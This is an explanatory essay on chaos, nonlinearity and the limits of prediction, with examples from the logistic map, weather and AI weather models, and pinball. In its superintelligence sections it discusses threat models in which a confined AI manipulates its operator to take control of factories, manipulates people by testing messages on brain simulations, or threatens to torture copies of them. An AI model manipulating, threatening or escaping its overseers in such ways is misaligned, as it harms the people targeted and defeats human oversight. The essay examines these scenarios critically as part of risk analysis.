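# Complex systems theory and AI forecasting: when chaos and nonlinearity justify scepticism about predictions

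## What complex systems theory claims and what counts as chaos

Complex systems theory is the study of systems of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the individual parts. Common examples are ant colonies, brains, economies and the atmosphere. The field took its present shape in the 1980s, largely around the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that opened in 1984. It drew on older mathematical work on nonlinear equations and chaos.

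Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use complex systems theory too, mostly to argue that something cannot be done. Some argue that nobody can understand a large AI system, or forecast AI progress, because both are complex and nonlinear. Others argue that complexity puts human-level AI out of reach, or that chaos would stop even a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, from foreseeing much. These arguments often use "complex", "nonlinear" and "chaotic" interchangeably, but the words name different properties. Only chaos has a rate that forecasters can use to calculate how far ahead they can predict.

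### Many parts and their joint behaviour

On a hot day, each bee in a hive responds to the heat where she is by fanning her wings or fetching water. The fanning cools the hive, which changes what the other bees do next. A complex systems researcher would point to the interaction between the bees, the feedback between the hive's temperature and the bees, and the steady temperature that no single bee maintains.

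That last item is a case of emergence, meaning large-scale behaviour that the individual parts do not show. Authors differ on what else the word requires. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) asks only for novelty. A piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not, and diamond and graphite differ in hardness and colour although both consist of carbon atoms. Other writers add that emergent behaviour must be unpredictable, sudden, or impossible to explain from the parts. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether any of these conditions is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The definition matters for forecasting because, if novelty is enough, emergent behaviour can be easy to predict, as the shine of gold is.

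Many in the field also consider adaptation central. Traders, immune cells and species, unlike molecules in a gas, change their behaviour in response to past outcomes. David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president, treats "complex system" as short for "complex adaptive system".

The most ambitious claim of complex systems theory is that very different systems share common patterns. A clear example from physics is that the pressure, volume and temperature of a thin gas are related in nearly the same way whichever gas it is, and people can use this relation without tracking individual molecules. Another recurring pattern is the phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour as one quantity passes a threshold, as when water freezes. Such a change can be predictable when the threshold is known, as it is for water, but is hard to forecast when nobody has located the threshold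 beforehand. Researchers have looked for similar regularities in cities, markets and ecosystems, but critics dispute how much they have found.

They also dispute what the field is about. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, found no concise definition, let alone one that all disciplines accept. They argued that some of the features scientists usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that others are too vague to be useful. Their own list of conditions is qualitative, and they allow that meeting all of them may not be sufficient. *What Is a Complex System?*, a review of Ladyman and Wiesner's later book of the same name, contrasts the field with biology, where common sense usually settles whether somebody is studying a living thing. "Complex system" is a recent term with no such ordinary meaning.

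Researchers define complex systems differently, and the choice of definition affects arguments about prediction. *What is a Complex System, After All?* presents several definitions. Masoller's is based on a large number of interdependent variables or interacting elements, which one could in principle count. Motter's requires behaviour that "cannot be inferred from the behavior of the parts themselves". Under a definition like Motter's, it is circular to argue that a system is hard to predict because it is complex.

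Whether a neural network belongs among these systems depends on how it works. An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, computes the loss (a single number for how far the outputs are from the desired ones) and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. The program chooses the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that a second run can repeat them. A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces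 of words. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text so far and running the whole text through the network again to choose the next.

A neural network in training qualifies as complex by the criteria in Ladyman and Wiesner's book. According to a review on a University of York site, the book discusses ten features because no single set of them is necessary and sufficient for every kind of complex system. The ten include a large number of components, a lack of central control, feedback from repeated interactions, and openness to the environment. A large network has billions of weights. The basic training rule changes each weight according to the signals at its two ends, without taking into account how the other weights are about to change. Those changes alter the signals in the next round, and data keeps coming in from outside. But we can infer very little about predictability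 from this, because a complex system can also be robust to small disturbances, which is close to the opposite of being chaotic. Ladyman and Wiesner count robustness among the products of complexity, and a large network usually keeps working after a few of its neurons are deleted.

### One equation, settled and chaotic

Nonlinear describes a system whose response is not proportional to its input. That covers almost everything in nature, so nonlinearity by itself tells a forecaster next to nothing. A single line of algebra, the logistic map, is enough to show this:

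x → r x (1 − x)

The biologist Robert May popularised the logistic map in 1976 as a model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next. The number x, between 0 and 1, is the population's size as a fraction of the largest possible, and the constant r represents how fast the population breeds. The map gives the next generation's x from the current one, and repeating the calculation gives later generations.

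When r is 2.5, an input of 0.2 gives 0.4, but doubling the input gives 0.6 rather than 0.8, so the map is nonlinear. It is also very easy to forecast. Starting from 0.3, the values run 0.525, 0.623, 0.587, 0.606, 0.597 and approach 0.6, as they do from every start strictly between 0 and 1. Close to 0.6, each step roughly halves the remaining distance, so an error in measuring the starting value fades away.

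Now set r to 4 and run the map twice, from 0.3 and from 0.300001.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The two runs stay nearly identical for ten steps. By step 20, one is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom, and from then on knowing one does not help to predict the other.

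Chaos is bounded deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Deterministic means that the same state always leads to the same next state. Bounded means that the values stay within a finite range. This condition is needed because differences can also grow exponentially without chaos. If a rule multiplies x by 1.1 at every step, the gap between two runs grows exponentially, but both runs climb for ever and an error of one per cent remains one per cent. In a chaotic system, the gap cannot keep growing, because the dynamics stretch small differences and then fold the result back into the same range. This separates nearby states and brings distant ones together.

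Mathematicians still argue over the exact wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), an entry that its author revised in 2024, goes through several definitions and finds counterexamples to all of them. The most popular among scientists relies on the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. (A trajectory is the exact path that a system takes.) If the initial error is δ₀, the error after t steps is roughly

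δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

A positive λ means that errors grow, a negative one that they shrink.

For the logistic map, λ is easy to compute. Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the curve at the current x, which is r − 2rx, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value. *Measuring Chaos*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses base-2 logarithms, which give λ in binary digits per step. At r = 2.5, the map settles at x = 0.6, where the slope is −0.5, and λ is ln 0.5, about −0.69. At r = 4, λ is ln 2, about +0.69, so small errors double, on average, at every step.

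If x is written as the square of the sine of an angle, one step of the map at r = 4 doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x doubles only on average, because its growth depends on x. A step multiplies a small error by nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1, but shrinks it when x lies between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens about one step in six. In those steps, the next value of x can be predicted more accurately than the current value was measured, even though the system is chaotic.

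From λ follows the predictability horizon, the time until an initial error has grown as large as the thing being predicted. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues (2001), in *Predictability*, a long review of the subject by four physicists, give it as

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

With an initial error of one in a million and a tolerance as wide as the whole range, the forecast horizon at r = 4 is 20 steps, as in the table. Improving the measurement a thousandfold, to one in a billion, extends the horizon to 30 steps, and another thousandfold improvement adds ten more. Chaos is a serious obstacle because the horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurement.

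The formula is an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent* explains that the exponential law strictly applies only to vanishingly small errors over unlimited time. A real error is finite, grows unevenly, and stops growing once it is as large as the system's range. This hardly matters for the logistic map, but in a system with many scales of motion, λ alone can give a badly wrong estimate of how far ahead the large features stay predictable.

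### What people mistake for chaos

Random noise is the most familiar look-alike for chaos, because both can produce series with no visible pattern. But chaos involves no chance, so the logistic map retraces exactly the same path when restarted from exactly the same number. Boffetta and colleagues give an example in which noise makes a system unpredictable without chaos. A ball moves in a landscape with two valleys under constant small random kicks. Two nearby balls that receive the same kicks draw together, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative, but if they receive different kicks they eventually end up in different valleys. The unpredictability comes from the kicks rather than from sensitivity to the starting point. Measuring the ball's current position more accurately would therefore not help for long, but knowing the coming kicks would.

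Parameter sensitivity is a forecast's strong dependence on an uncertain constant in the model. The earlier rule that multiplies x by 1.1 at each step, starting from 0.5, gives about 59 after 50 steps. If the constant is really 1.2, the answer is about 4,550. A forecaster who cannot tell 1.1 from 1.2 could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 70, even though the rule is not chaotic. With steady growth like this, an estimate of the constant that is ten times better keeps the forecast within the same percentage error for about ten times as long. In the chaotic logistic map, a tenfold better measurement of the starting state extends the forecast by only three or four steps. The two problems can occur together. Boffetta and colleagues show that in a chaotic system, a small error in a constant soon acts like an error of similar size in the starting state.

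Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, gave the name computational irreducibility to the property of a process whose outcome cannot be found faster than by running it step by step. People often treat this as another word for chaos, and the logistic map at r = 4 is a counterexample. Thanks to the angle-doubling trick there is a formula that jumps straight to step n:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

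The map is chaotic but has a shortcut. The shortcut reduces the computation needed, but predicting step 1,000 still requires the starting value to about 300 decimal places. Conversely, a computer program may have no shortcut, but if its user knows the code and the exact input, there is no initial error to grow, and a faster machine running the same program will reach the answer first.

The last thing confused with chaos is unexplained interaction, where parts affect one another in ways nobody has yet described. This is a gap in knowledge that research can close, and it is compatible with very good predictions. Doctors gave aspirin for fever for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how it acts, and they knew quite well what it would do. By contrast, the mechanism of the chaotic logistic map is fully described by a one-line equation, but nobody can use six-digit data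 to predict where the map will be after 25 steps.

### What it takes to establish chaos

Having many interacting parts is poor evidence that a system is chaotic. The logistic map can be chaotic with only one variable. In a row of a million balls connected by ideal springs, every ball affects every other, but chaos is impossible because the equations are linear and can be rewritten as a million independent vibrations.

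Researchers can test a system for chaos by running two copies from states that differ by a tiny amount and measuring how fast the gap grows. They repeat this from many starting states, because the growth rate varies from one to another. During each run, they periodically shrink the gap back to its original size so that it never gets as large as the system's whole range, and they average the growth rates. A steady positive average in a bounded system is good evidence of chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on weaker evidence, since one can fit an exponential curve to almost any growth in noisy data.

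Noise can also make two copies of a system drift apart, so experimenters have to check for it separately. This is much easier with computer programs than with living cells or markets, where nobody can reproduce the same random events in two copies. An experimenter can fix a program's random seed and run two copies without perturbing either. If they still drift apart, there is another source of noise, perhaps the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the experimenter has to remove or measure it before calling any divergence chaos.

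Anyone with only a record of past behaviour is in a much weaker position. Boffetta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaspard and colleagues tracked the jittering of a tiny particle in a liquid, recorded about 150,000 positions, and concluded from their statistics that the molecules' motion is chaotic. Boffetta and colleagues object that there were too few data points, which limited the detail the analysis could resolve, and that the conclusion assumed the system was deterministic. They add that other mechanisms, including noise and a deterministic system without chaos, can produce the same result. Other physicists estimated that an experimenter would need at least 10³⁴ data points to distinguish real molecular chaos from one of the non-chaotic alternatives. If 150,000 measurements could not establish whether the molecules' motion was chaotic, a few dozen points on a chart of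 an economic or technological trend will not establish whether that trend is.

### What stays predictable when the path does not

Forecasters often need only an aggregate, such as an average, a total or a distribution over many paths or a long stretch of time. Such quantities can remain predictable even when the system is chaotic. At r = 4 the logistic map spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third above 0.75 and a third in between, and its average is 0.5. This holds for almost every starting value. The two runs in the table bear no resemblance to each other after step 20, yet they share the same long-run distribution. The map's position at step 1,000 can be forecast only as a set of probabilities, but those probabilities are exact.

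The stability of averages also explains why simulations of chaotic systems are worth running. An ordinary computer stores about 16 digits, so its version of the map loses the true path after about fifty steps. For one class of strongly chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that the computer's wrong path stays close to a true path with a slightly different starting point. An accurate simulation then gets the statistics right even though it doesn't follow the original path.

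Boffetta and colleagues discuss systems of many chaotic units that all influence one another. An observer who measures such a system very finely finds that errors grow as fast as they do in a single unit. An observer who follows only the average, and ignores differences smaller than about one over the square root of the number of units, can find a much smaller error-growth exponent and so a much longer predictability horizon. The same system can therefore have two horizons, depending on what is being predicted and how precisely.

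Long-run odds for one chaotic map can be wrong for a similar one. At r = 3.83 the logistic map settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, so odds worked out for r = 4 would be worthless there. In a harsher example, Boffetta and colleagues take another chaotic map, which multiplies x by 4 and keeps the part after the decimal point, and alter it over about a twelfth of its range. A run of the altered map can look just like the original for a while, but almost every run eventually lands on two-thirds and stays there. The original map's long-run average is one-half, and a forecaster who relied on it would have had no warning from the early data.

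## Weather and pinball, where chaos has been measured

Researchers have measured chaos more thoroughly in the weather than in almost any other system that people want to forecast. The work began in 1961, when Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to repeat part of an earlier run of a simple weather simulation. He restarted it from the middle using values from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had stored six, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the rounding error grew until the two had nothing in common.

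In 1963 Lorenz published a much smaller example, a drastic simplification of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and y and z describe how the temperature varies through the layer. The system is chaotic. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so a small error doubles roughly every 0.8 units.

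### A limit that better data cannot move

The horizon formula implies that a forecaster could predict a system with a single exponent as far ahead as they liked, if they measured its initial state precisely enough. In 1969, in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion*, Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than that. It contains motions of every size, from waves that span a continent to gusts around a building, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. An error about the gusts soon becomes an error about a cloud, and later about the storm around the cloud. Finer measurements confine the initial error to smaller motions, but errors spread from those to larger ones so quickly that the forecaster gains little time.

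A rough calculation shows why eliminating errors in ever smaller motions extends a forecast by less and less. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from motions half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. In the standard theory of turbulence, each earlier doubling in size takes about 0.63 times as long as the next. An error that starts in motions 1/32 the size of the largest then takes 12.2 days to reach them, and one that starts at 1/1024 the size takes 13.4 days. Even if the error starts in infinitely small motions, it takes only 13.5 days. Lorenz's model gave about an hour of predictability for individual clouds, a few days for storms and a few weeks for the largest patterns. He noted that the limit exists only if the small motions carry enough energy.

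Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead trace the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. They also cite recent work by Shen and colleagues, who consider Lorenz's 1969 model a good illustration but a poor basis for a numerical estimate, because it leaves out the loss of energy to friction and the process by which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts. Lorenz later made the same criticism.

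Nobody can run the atmosphere twice, so researchers test for chaos by running weather models twice from slightly different starting conditions. In detailed physics-based models, these experiments put the limit of prediction at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Actual forecasts stop being useful at around ten days because they start with much larger errors. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing those starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

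### Ensembles and climate

Weather services have adapted by running each forecast many times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced these ensembles in 1992 and has long run about fifty forecasts at a time. Each starts from a slightly different state compatible with the day's measurements, and the forecasters also vary parts of the model they are unsure about. If 35 of 50 runs predict rain in Hamburg on Thursday, the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of rain. Forecasters can check such probabilities against the record, since it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days with this forecast.

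The spread of the runs also shows how far ahead the weather can be predicted on a particular day. Errors grow unevenly in the atmosphere, as they do in the logistic map. The runs may stay close together for a week under a stationary high-pressure system, whereas they would diverge in two days if a storm were developing. Averaging the runs cancels details on which they disagree, which extends some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

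Beyond that, a forecaster can still predict the climate, meaning the distribution of weather over many years. A forecaster in March can't know whether it will rain in Chicago on 20 July, but does know that July will be warmer than January. The distribution depends mostly on sunlight, the composition of the air and the heat stored in the oceans, regardless of today's winds. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere changes the long-run odds, as changing r does in the logistic map, whereas a change in today's winds is like a different starting value.

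Most of the large errors in climate projections come from parameter sensitivity. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4 °C of eventual warming. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about how clouds respond, and more precise measurements of today's weather would not narrow the range.

The long-run odds in a chaotic system are not always stable either. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, mentions some chaotic systems whose statistics change unpredictably and others that settle into different patterns depending on where they start. Part of the climate may be of the latter kind if the Atlantic's overturning circulation has a second, weaker state, as it does in some models.

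Meteorologists call the period from two weeks to two months ahead the predictability desert. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI models do poorly there partly because they are trained to reproduce fine details that nobody can predict that far ahead. They built a model that forecasts only slowly varying components of the weather. This is coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts what matters. Their model roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

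### Testing the limit with machine-learning models

AI weather models need far less data than one sceptical calculation suggested. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, are neural networks that take in the state of the atmosphere and output its state some hours later. Feeding the output back into the network extends the forecast. Their developers trained them on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The earlier calculation had put the data needed for this kind of forecasting at 10³⁰ years. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), such networks now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures.

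That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the past for a day closely resembling today and use what happened next as the forecast. The atmosphere has so many variables that a close enough match almost never occurs. A neural network fits a smooth rule to all the data at once and can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another. So the estimate was at best a limit on forecasting by matching past days.

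Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They started from the reanalysis for a given day, ran a short forecast and compared it with the actual weather. Then they computed how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and adjusted those numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast. Neural networks are trained with the same method, but Vonich and Hakim adjusted the input instead of the weights.

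They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the procedure to 32 days. Forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern then stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days.

All of these are hindcasts, because the procedure needs the later weather to find the right starting state. Chaos makes such fitting in hindsight easier. In the logistic map at r = 4, starting values within about two millionths of 0.3 can produce any value at step 20, so matching a single later value after the fact proves nothing about forecasting. Vonich and Hakim's task was harder because the adjusted run had to match every six-hourly state, and the starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent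 as many numbers as the full 32-day sequence. The adjustments were also no larger than ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

It is less clear that the adjustments corrected such errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather cannot use all of the adjusted inputs, which explains some of the difference. But many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, and experts whom Voosen (2025) consulted for *Science* also cautioned that the adjusted states may not match the real atmosphere.

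To test this directly, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and made small corrections to GraphCast's weights for each date. The forecasts improved about as much as they had from adjusting the starting state. When the researchers adjusted both together, many combinations worked equally well, so they could not tell from a good fit whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64 to 10 per cent. Changes that pass this test are more plausibly corrections to the estimated state of the atmosphere, though two networks trained on the same reanalysis may share some mistakes.

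A separate objection is that AI models may have the wrong kind of error growth. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, reported that errors in AI forecasts grow at about the same rate however small they are at the start. Errors in Lorenz's 1963 system grow similarly. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow very fast where warm air rises and vapour condenses, then spread to larger motions and reach planetary scale after about two weeks. Anyone relying on a model without this rapid early growth would wrongly conclude that accurate enough measurements allow forecasts arbitrarily far ahead. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several more models and found faster early growth in some, but it came from numerical noise.

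GraphCast is chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from pairs of nearly identical states, the difference between them doubled about once a day from the third day onwards. They accept that the model lacks the faster error growth seen at small scales, but doubt that this matters much. Their adjusted runs followed the weather recorded in the reanalysis for about four weeks. If small disturbances had pushed the real atmosphere onto a new large-scale path in the second week, a model without those disturbances should have diverged from it. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

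Their later experiments weaken this inference, because the tuning evidently compensates for errors in the model and might also compensate for missing disturbances. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for the missing growth that also counts against the inference. They used a test system that Lorenz devised in 1996, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, and trained identically designed networks on records of it that varied in detail. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Their Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the real one. Networks trained on the complete record reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

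On this account, a network trained on coarse data captures the average influence of small motions on large ones, but not the error growth they bring. It forecasts well at the ranges people use, but a predictability horizon measured inside it describes a smoother system than the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0, with error growth closer to that of a physics-based model. Chaos may not explain the whole drop, because the one-hour version also needs 24 times as many steps and its own errors can add up at each one.

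The two-week limit is therefore less settled than textbooks suggest, but nobody has yet exceeded it with a real 30-day forecast made this way. The dispute hardly matters for today's forecasts because, as Sidik noted in the magazine *Eos*, measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison.

### Twelve bounces

The atmosphere is too complicated for anyone to derive its error growth by hand. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses a simpler case to show that chaos limits even a superintelligence. Heninger considers three round disks near the top of a pinball table, each with a radius R of 2 cm and with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces between the disks without losing speed.

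Take two balls that travel in parallel towards a disk, a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. If the ball's path is a distance b off the disk's centre, then b = R sin θ, where θ is the angle at which it hits, so the two angles differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ). A bounce turns the ball through twice θ, and the two paths therefore leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least

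2L dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ

apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the error grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5, at every bounce.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. After 12 bounces an error of that size has grown by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Better measurements help very little:

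| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 0.0001 nanometres | 16.2 |

Each thousandfold improvement adds 4.3 bounces, because 5 multiplied by itself 4.3 times is about 1,000. (The ball usually escapes from between the disks before long, so physicists call this transient chaos. The errors grow exponentially only while the ball remains there.)

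Heninger argues that a pinball's position cannot be known more exactly than the width of an atom, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes velocity less exact as position becomes more exact. For something as heavy as a pinball, this trade-off matters only at much smaller scales than he suggests. In theory, the position of an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could be known to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres before the uncertainty in its velocity mattered as much, which would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces. In practice, the jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast well before then. The exact limit is therefore debatable, but Heninger's main point about prediction still holds, because knowing the position ten million times more precisely adds only ten bounces.

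### From pinball to superintelligence

Heninger concludes that there is a limit to what any intelligence can do with a chaotic system. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it could not predict the twentieth. He extends this to skill in general, arguing that "if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently.

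AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to debates about the dangers of AI. It first disputes a story in which a confined AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI in control of factories. A chaotic process would intervene somewhere along such a chain, and no intelligence could foresee the result.

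As AI Impacts acknowledges, few people's worries depend on that story. The more important question is how much room there is for skill above the human level. There is plenty in chess but none in noughts and crosses, because most adults already play it perfectly. There is also almost none in forecasting a long series of bounces, because nobody can do it. If many important tasks were like forecasting the bounces, a superintelligence might have less of an advantage over people than its intelligence suggests.

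In a related argument from 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggested that intelligence helps most in short-term work, where detailed prediction is possible. They cited Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive scores than chief executives and members of parliament. They concluded that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

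AI Impacts also applies the argument to the brain. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second. Where that happens, even the best possible copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. This would hamper an AI that planned to manipulate someone by testing messages on a simulation of them, or that threatened to torture exact copies of them.

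It might also hamper whole brain emulation, the proposal to create a mind by simulating a brain in detail, if no level of coarse-graining captured what matters. But an emulation does not have to follow the exact path of one brain. A person whose neurons had fired slightly differently this morning would still be the same person in most respects, and an emulation that behaved in ways that person might have behaved would be good enough for many purposes. Heninger and Johnson see this possibility, but they doubt that the brain's statistics are always stable enough to simulate. (Some writers go further and argue that complexity puts human-level AI out of reach altogether.)

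### Steering instead of forecasting

The bouncing-ball calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch, but real pinball players have flippers. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, which wipes out the accumulated error, and then shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as evidence that players must avoid chaos. His critics argue that it shows a limit on prediction need not limit skill, because such players can keep scoring for hours. Raising the prediction limit from 12 bounces to 13, or even to 120, would not change their scores.

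A player who could correct the ball's course after every bounce would not need to avoid the disks either. Suppose the player can place the ball to within a millimetre, which is ten million times the width of an atom. By the next bounce the error has grown to five or six millimetres, and the player cuts it back to one. Repeating this keeps the ball between the disks indefinitely, because each correction comes before the exponentially growing error gets large.

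The logistic map shows how little force it can take to hold a chaotic system steady. At r = 4 the value 0.75 leads to itself, but any small deviation from it doubles at the next step, so an undisturbed run never stays there. Someone who can change r slightly at each step can keep it there. They wait until the map comes near 0.75 by itself, say at 0.74, and lower r to 3.898 for one step, which makes the next value 0.75. An error in measuring the map's value, x, would make the result slightly wrong, and another small change to r would correct it. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind, and experimenters have since used it on real chaotic systems.

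Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, but this does not make the system easy to control, because the controller has to know which push to give. That takes a forecast that reaches at least as far ahead as the push's effect. A butterfly's wingbeat may decide whether a hurricane forms next month, but nobody could choose the right wingbeat, because next month is beyond the predictability horizon. Steering works when the controller can measure the system and act on it several times within the horizon. An AI cannot do this if it has lost contact with the system, or if its only move is a single remark to an operator. AI Impacts is therefore right about the story of the operator's tone of voice.

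In *Prediction: The Long and Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied the general trade-off between short-range and long-range accuracy. In their model, a decision-maker repeatedly adapts to a changing environment, using forecasts of varying quality for the near and distant future, and each adjustment has a cost. Short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones because the decision-maker can change course later. Even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain, accuracy about the near future can be worth much more than accuracy about the distant future. The model is about economic decisions in general, not AI, but it applies to anyone who can revise a plan.

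Other plans don't require a forecast of the chaotic part. A city can build a sea wall without knowing when the next storm will come. A government that stops subsidising houses on exposed coasts reduces hurricane damage decades later, whatever path each hurricane takes. Both rely on the long-run odds, which chaos often leaves intact. AI Impacts acknowledges much of this in its caveats. It notes that engineers can sometimes design the chaos out of a system, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern occurs, and that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic.

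### Ceilings and relative advantage

Forecasters who face the same limit can still differ in how far ahead they predict. In the table of bounces, one who measures to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces ahead, and one who measures to the nearest nanometre can predict ten. Neither will ever predict thirty, but the second would consistently do better than the first. In a conflict, an AI would need to predict better than its opponents. How far it fell short of perfect prediction would matter only if its opponents were already close to perfect.

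If the argument from chaos showed that a superintelligence would have little power, it would show the same about humans, because its premises apply to them too. Chaos is common, people cannot predict it, and plans require some prediction. Yet people have built aircraft that fly through turbulent air and vaccines that work in bodies full of unpredictable chemistry. They did this by finding parts of the world that are regular enough to use. Showing that a superintelligence could do little more would require showing that people have already found nearly all of those parts. Neither a Lyapunov exponent nor the pinball calculation can establish that, and continuing scientific progress is some evidence against it.

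Chaos does support a narrower conclusion, that extra intelligence cannot push a forecast much past the horizon where somebody has measured the error growth and the forecaster can neither intervene nor settle for averages. How often an AI would need such a forecast is an empirical question. Manipulation, for example, can succeed without one. A telephone fraudster cannot predict the victim's neurons a second ahead, but manages by adjusting the story after every answer. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not yet done so. That would be better evidence of how far a machine could manipulate people than the chaos in their neurons.

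## Random deep networks, where the theory made a numerical prediction

In 2023 Oliver Habryka and Nora Ammann, in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, debated whether the field had achieved much. Habryka runs the forum LessWrong, and Ammann then directed a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Habryka asked, "Where are the wins?" He had several times worked through papers by complex systems researchers and concluded that they had no real substance.

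Ammann agreed that some work labelled complex systems is hollow, but defended the methods. She argued that complex systems researchers share mathematical tools from physics, network science and dynamical systems, and try them on many subjects. One of her examples was complexity economics, which drops the usual assumptions that people are fully rational and all alike and that markets are in equilibrium. Habryka wanted to know whether it worked. He suspected that one advertised success, an index of national economies said to predict their growth, would turn out to be rigged. He searched for a debunking, found none and became a little less sceptical.

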